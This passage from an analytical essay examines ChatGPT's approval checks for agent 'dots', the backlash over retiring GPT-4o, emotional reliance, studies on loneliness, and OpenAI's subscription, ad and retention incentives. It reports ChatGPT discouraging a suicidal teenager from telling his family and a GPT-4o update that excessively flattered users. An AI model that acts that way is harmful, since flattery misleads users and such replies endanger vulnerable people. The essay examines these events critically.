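Anthropic published these numbers when it made the automatic check the default, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. A command is also harder to judge than a question about a $300 refund. Still, accuracy in the refund calculation depends heavily on the user's attention. If the user caught only 13.6% of the dot's early errors, not all of them, about 62% of the requests that went ahead would be correct, rather than 86%.

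OpenAI's answer for dots is partly to let users set preferences in advance, through Custom Rules, for what a dot may do. The separate check runs before the dot acts. A sensible rule might let the dot file receipts freely but make it ask before writing to anyone outside the family. This should reduce requests and leave people more attention for the serious ones. However, users also have to foresee what could go wrong, and Turley's argument for initiative was that most people find it hard enough to say what they want to hand over.

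In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, the campaign group Privacy International expects companies to weaken data controls over time, because agents become more useful with access to more data. It quotes OpenAI's assurance from the ChatGPT agent launch that "you're always in control". OpenAI's later choices partly fit the prediction. In 2025 users had to take over the browser and log in themselves, whereas a dot can now log in with saved details after one approval. OpenAI also loosened the default for health data, though most users had already chosen that setting, so the pressure to ask permission less often comes partly from users.

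A user who reads every approval request can still consent only for themselves. Since August 2026, Mac users have been able to let ChatGPT search years of their Apple Messages conversations. Sataua (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the other people in those conversations don't have to agree. An assistant that helps with someone's life can't avoid learning about their friends and family, who are never asked for approval.

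## Reliance, attachment and commercial incentives

An assistant that makes no mistakes can still leave people worse off if they depend on it too much. OpenAI learned how strongly some users felt about ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and immediately removed GPT-4o, the model most people had been using.

### The protest over GPT-4o

The change set off the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Heath read Turley comments from Reddit, including "I lost my friend overnight" and one from a user who was scared to talk to GPT-5 because it felt like cheating. Within about a week OpenAI was bringing GPT-4o back for paying users.

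Turley said that the decision had nothing to do with saving money. He had wanted to spare ordinary users the choice between models, and had kept the old ones on the $200 Pro plan, but he hadn't realized how many devoted users were on cheaper plans. He was also surprised that people could feel so strongly about one model's personality. He told Heath that OpenAI had long been concerned about people becoming "overly reliant on AI". He had not wanted to build something that users would call their only and best friend. That felt to him "like a side effect" that OpenAI should study closely.

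That is only partly convincing. The day before the release, Turley had told Rachitsky that GPT-5 felt "a bit more human", and was pleased that people had "a buddy to talk to about really difficult things". After the protest he promised to give GPT-5 more of GPT-4o's warmth. He probably never intended ChatGPT to be anyone's only friend, but the qualities that make it pleasant company for most people may also make some of them attached to it. Memory seems to be one of these qualities. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, participants reported that larger memory limits had deepened the relationship. Some felt that the change to GPT-5 had almost "silenced" their companion.

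Turley also promised that if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, it would tell people when and how, as it already did for businesses and developers. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, which kept the promise but gave people only 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could still use GPT-4o in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT they had tailored themselves, until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

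OpenAI's justification was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. At ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people. The figure is also weak evidence about users on the free plan, since OpenAI had restored the model for paying customers.

### A struggling family member

Turley told Heath that work on these problems would continue until OpenAI could "unequivocally endorse the product to a struggling family member", such as someone who has just had a breakup. When Heath suggested that ChatGPT had not yet met this standard, Turley wasn't sure that was right, but he acknowledged that it had sometimes fallen short. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a post Turley worked on, sets a slightly weaker standard. OpenAI's staff should feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support, but they wouldn't need to have recommended it.

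Turley wanted ChatGPT to continue such conversations but change the kind of help it gives. If a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through and leave the decision to them. Refusing such conversations might be safest for OpenAI, but Turley called that "the easy way out", because some people have nobody else to talk to. He told Rachitsky that most technology companies avoid risky uses once they become large, and that OpenAI would regret not letting a model that did well on medical tests help people.

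This is a good argument against a blanket refusal, which would also harm some people. But people with nobody else to talk to are probably the most likely to become attached, so the users who benefit are largely the ones at risk. The standard has no measurable threshold, and OpenAI itself decides whether ChatGPT has met it.

ChatGPT clearly did not meet that standard for everyone in 2025. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, had signed up for help with schoolwork and later began talking to ChatGPT about suicide. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family. He took his own life in April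 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The reported cases don't show how common such crises are among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, and some of these people might have had a crisis anyway. But it is hard to imagine anyone who knew about these cases recommending that version of ChatGPT to a struggling relative without reservation.

### Reminders, experts and routing

Turley pointed to several measures, including the break reminders that OpenAI added to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. Users can easily dismiss a reminder by clicking "Keep chatting", one of its two buttons. Turley also cited advice from more than 90 experts in over 30 countries. OpenAI described them in its post as physicians, including psychiatrists, pediatricians and general practitioners, who helped write criteria for judging how ChatGPT handles long conversations.

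The third measure changed which model answers. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. After strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Turley explained the system on September 28 in a statement that Willison reproduced. When a conversation becomes emotional, ChatGPT may pass a message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 meant to take extra care. The switch is temporary, and ChatGPT will name the active model if asked.

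Routing therefore affected the people who had campaigned to get GPT-4o back. They could choose it again, but another model might answer when they most wanted GPT-4o. That is frustrating for an adult who has paid for a particular model, but routing is defensible because outside experts found GPT-5 safer and someone in distress cannot easily judge which model will help them.

### How many users are attached

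In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI looked for patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

The estimate is rough because such conversations are rare and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. The estimate also counts only what people reveal in their chats. Someone who has gradually stopped asking friends for advice, or who no longer writes an email without help, might show no sign of attachment.

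OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory responses to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult examples found 42% fewer undesirable answers. The two figures have different baselines, so they don't contradict each other. In OpenAI's reviews of conversations about mental health, suicide and reliance, clinicians agreed on whether an answer was good only 71% to 77% of the time.

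### Experiments on loneliness and reliance

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had begun studying the question in late 2024, when they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The researchers assigned people at random to text or voice, but the participants decided how long to chat. Voice made no difference, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

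The study's randomization can show the effect of voice, but not of heavy use, because lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more. Jason Phang, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the study, warned in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* that the findings were "correlations from a preliminary study".

A later experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested the effects of taking AI away. The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect that would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also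 met more people in person, with no significant change in working time. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations.

Few of these people used ChatGPT as a friend. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants wrote that, without AI, they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. So an assistant may make people slightly lonelier just by being useful. This is awkward for Turley, whose strategy paper listed interactions with real people among ChatGPT's competitors.

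There are reasons for caution. The participants knew how long they had to go without AI and reported their own loneliness, and only 442 of them answered the follow-up. Abstaining did not significantly improve their mood or broader well-being. Still, the study is better evidence of cause and effect than the earlier correlation.

In a Google DeepMind trial, how close people felt to a chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalization. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another's received information from a survey, and the third's had no information about its user. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The paper also describes an earlier trial in which access to past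 chats made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, but had no effect on their social or emotional health. Five days is a short time to test a memory feature that is meant to learn about a user over months or years.

There is even less evidence on initiative. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a small study of unprompted AI help, a substantial majority of participants (22) preferred the system to step in. But some comments suggested that people might put off acting in the hope that help would come. An assistant that makes the first suggestion could also leave people less used to starting things themselves. Dots are only about two months old, so it is too early to know how using one for a year affects people.

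### The subscription argument

Turley's main reason for expecting OpenAI to handle these risks well was its business model. He made the same argument to Heath and to Rachitsky:

1. ChatGPT is free to use, and people who like it pay for a subscription.
2. A subscriber who spends more time in ChatGPT doesn't pay more, so OpenAI has no incentive to keep people there.
3. OpenAI does well when ChatGPT helps people with their goals, so its interests match theirs.

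Turley contrasted this with social media, where he thought the business pushed companies away from doing the right thing. The OpenAI post adds that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

Turley's claim about time is, if anything, stronger than he made it sound, because every answer uses computing power, which he told BG2Pod was scarcer than staff. A flat-fee subscriber who chats all night costs OpenAI more than one who asks a single question.

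But OpenAI's interests may differ from its users'. People may keep paying for a subscription because ChatGPT helps them or because they can't face losing it, and OpenAI earns money either way. For example, after the GPT-4o protest, Turley said OpenAI would make the old model available to Plus subscribers, so a free user who missed it had a reason to start paying $20 a month. OpenAI may have restricted access because old models are expensive to run, but it still stood to earn money from the attachment that Turley called a side effect.

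*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that comfort from an AI changes what people expect, so that they turn to it more and to other people less. It also argues that business models and personalization strengthen this cycle, even for people who never use a companion app. The paper is mainly an argument, but it describes a kind of dependence that time limits would not prevent.

### Ads

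In August 2025 Turley would not rule out ads. He told Heath that ChatGPT was "magical" because users got the best answer for them, with "no other stakeholder in the middle". Any ads would have to preserve that, and he thought such ads would be novel. He was also considering a commission on purchases made through ChatGPT, as long as it did not influence the recommendations. His biggest worry was that even if the recommendations were independent, users might not realize it.

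In December 2025 Altman paused work on advertising so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges*. OpenAI announced ads the next month.

By March OpenAI was running ad pilots, and Turley defended them on BG2Pod as a way to give more people access to its best models. In many countries people have no credit card or don't use one for software, so subscriptions exclude them. He was proud that OpenAI had published its principles before it had really started running ads. Those principles required ChatGPT's answers to be independent of the ads and OpenAI to respect users' privacy. He said the most common question about ads was how to run one.

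Keeping answers independent of ads would satisfy the condition Turley had set in August. But for users who see ads, he could no longer say that OpenAI gained nothing from extra time, because a user who stays longer gives the company more chances to show ads. The incentive to keep users longer is probably weaker than at a social network, since long conversations are expensive to run and late-night ones about loneliness may not interest many advertisers.

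### Retention and the "Code Orange"

Even before the ads, OpenAI cared a lot about whether people came back. On BG2Pod, Agrawal asked Turley to divide 100 points among measures such as revenue, daily users and retention. Turley gave all 100 to long-term retention, which he described as "whether enough people are coming back in three months". He added that the real aim was to help people with their goals and that no single number measured this.

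Turley's preference for retention over time spent is consistent, because someone who uses ChatGPT for five minutes a month to check a contract counts as retained, as does someone who talks to it for eight hours a day. But retention can't be used to tell satisfied customers from dependent ones. Zhao and colleagues give a further reason for concern, having found that the benefit of giving up AI was larger for people who had had their accounts longest but did not depend on how many minutes a day they had used it. Long-standing users may differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that modest use over a long period may matter more than long sessions.

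In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. It had released the update despite a warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, partly because testers came back to it more often. OpenAI has since tested its models for flattery, and Turley told Rachitsky that GPT-5 was an improvement.

Six months later, in October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four of them who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

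Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say who wrote the memo, and the goal concerned how many people used ChatGPT in a day, not how long they stayed. OpenAI could reach it by attracting new users or by getting weekly users to come every day. The second is closer to forming a habit than Turley's three-month measure is. The deadline is also hard to reconcile with what Turley had told Heath in August, that near-term decisions driven by metrics usually ruin a product.

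OpenAI replied that it tracks whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true. People go back to a good dentist without being thought dependent. Turley also said that many people who stop using ChatGPT return months later, once they have found more things it can do for them. This looks more like discovering a useful tool than like compulsion, which would make staying away for months less likely.

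OpenAI could learn more by asking returning users whether they achieved what they came for and whether they would like to use ChatGPT less. Return rates alone will be harder to interpret now that dots can text some users first, because a person who opens ChatGPT to answer a dot's text has not come back on their own initiative.
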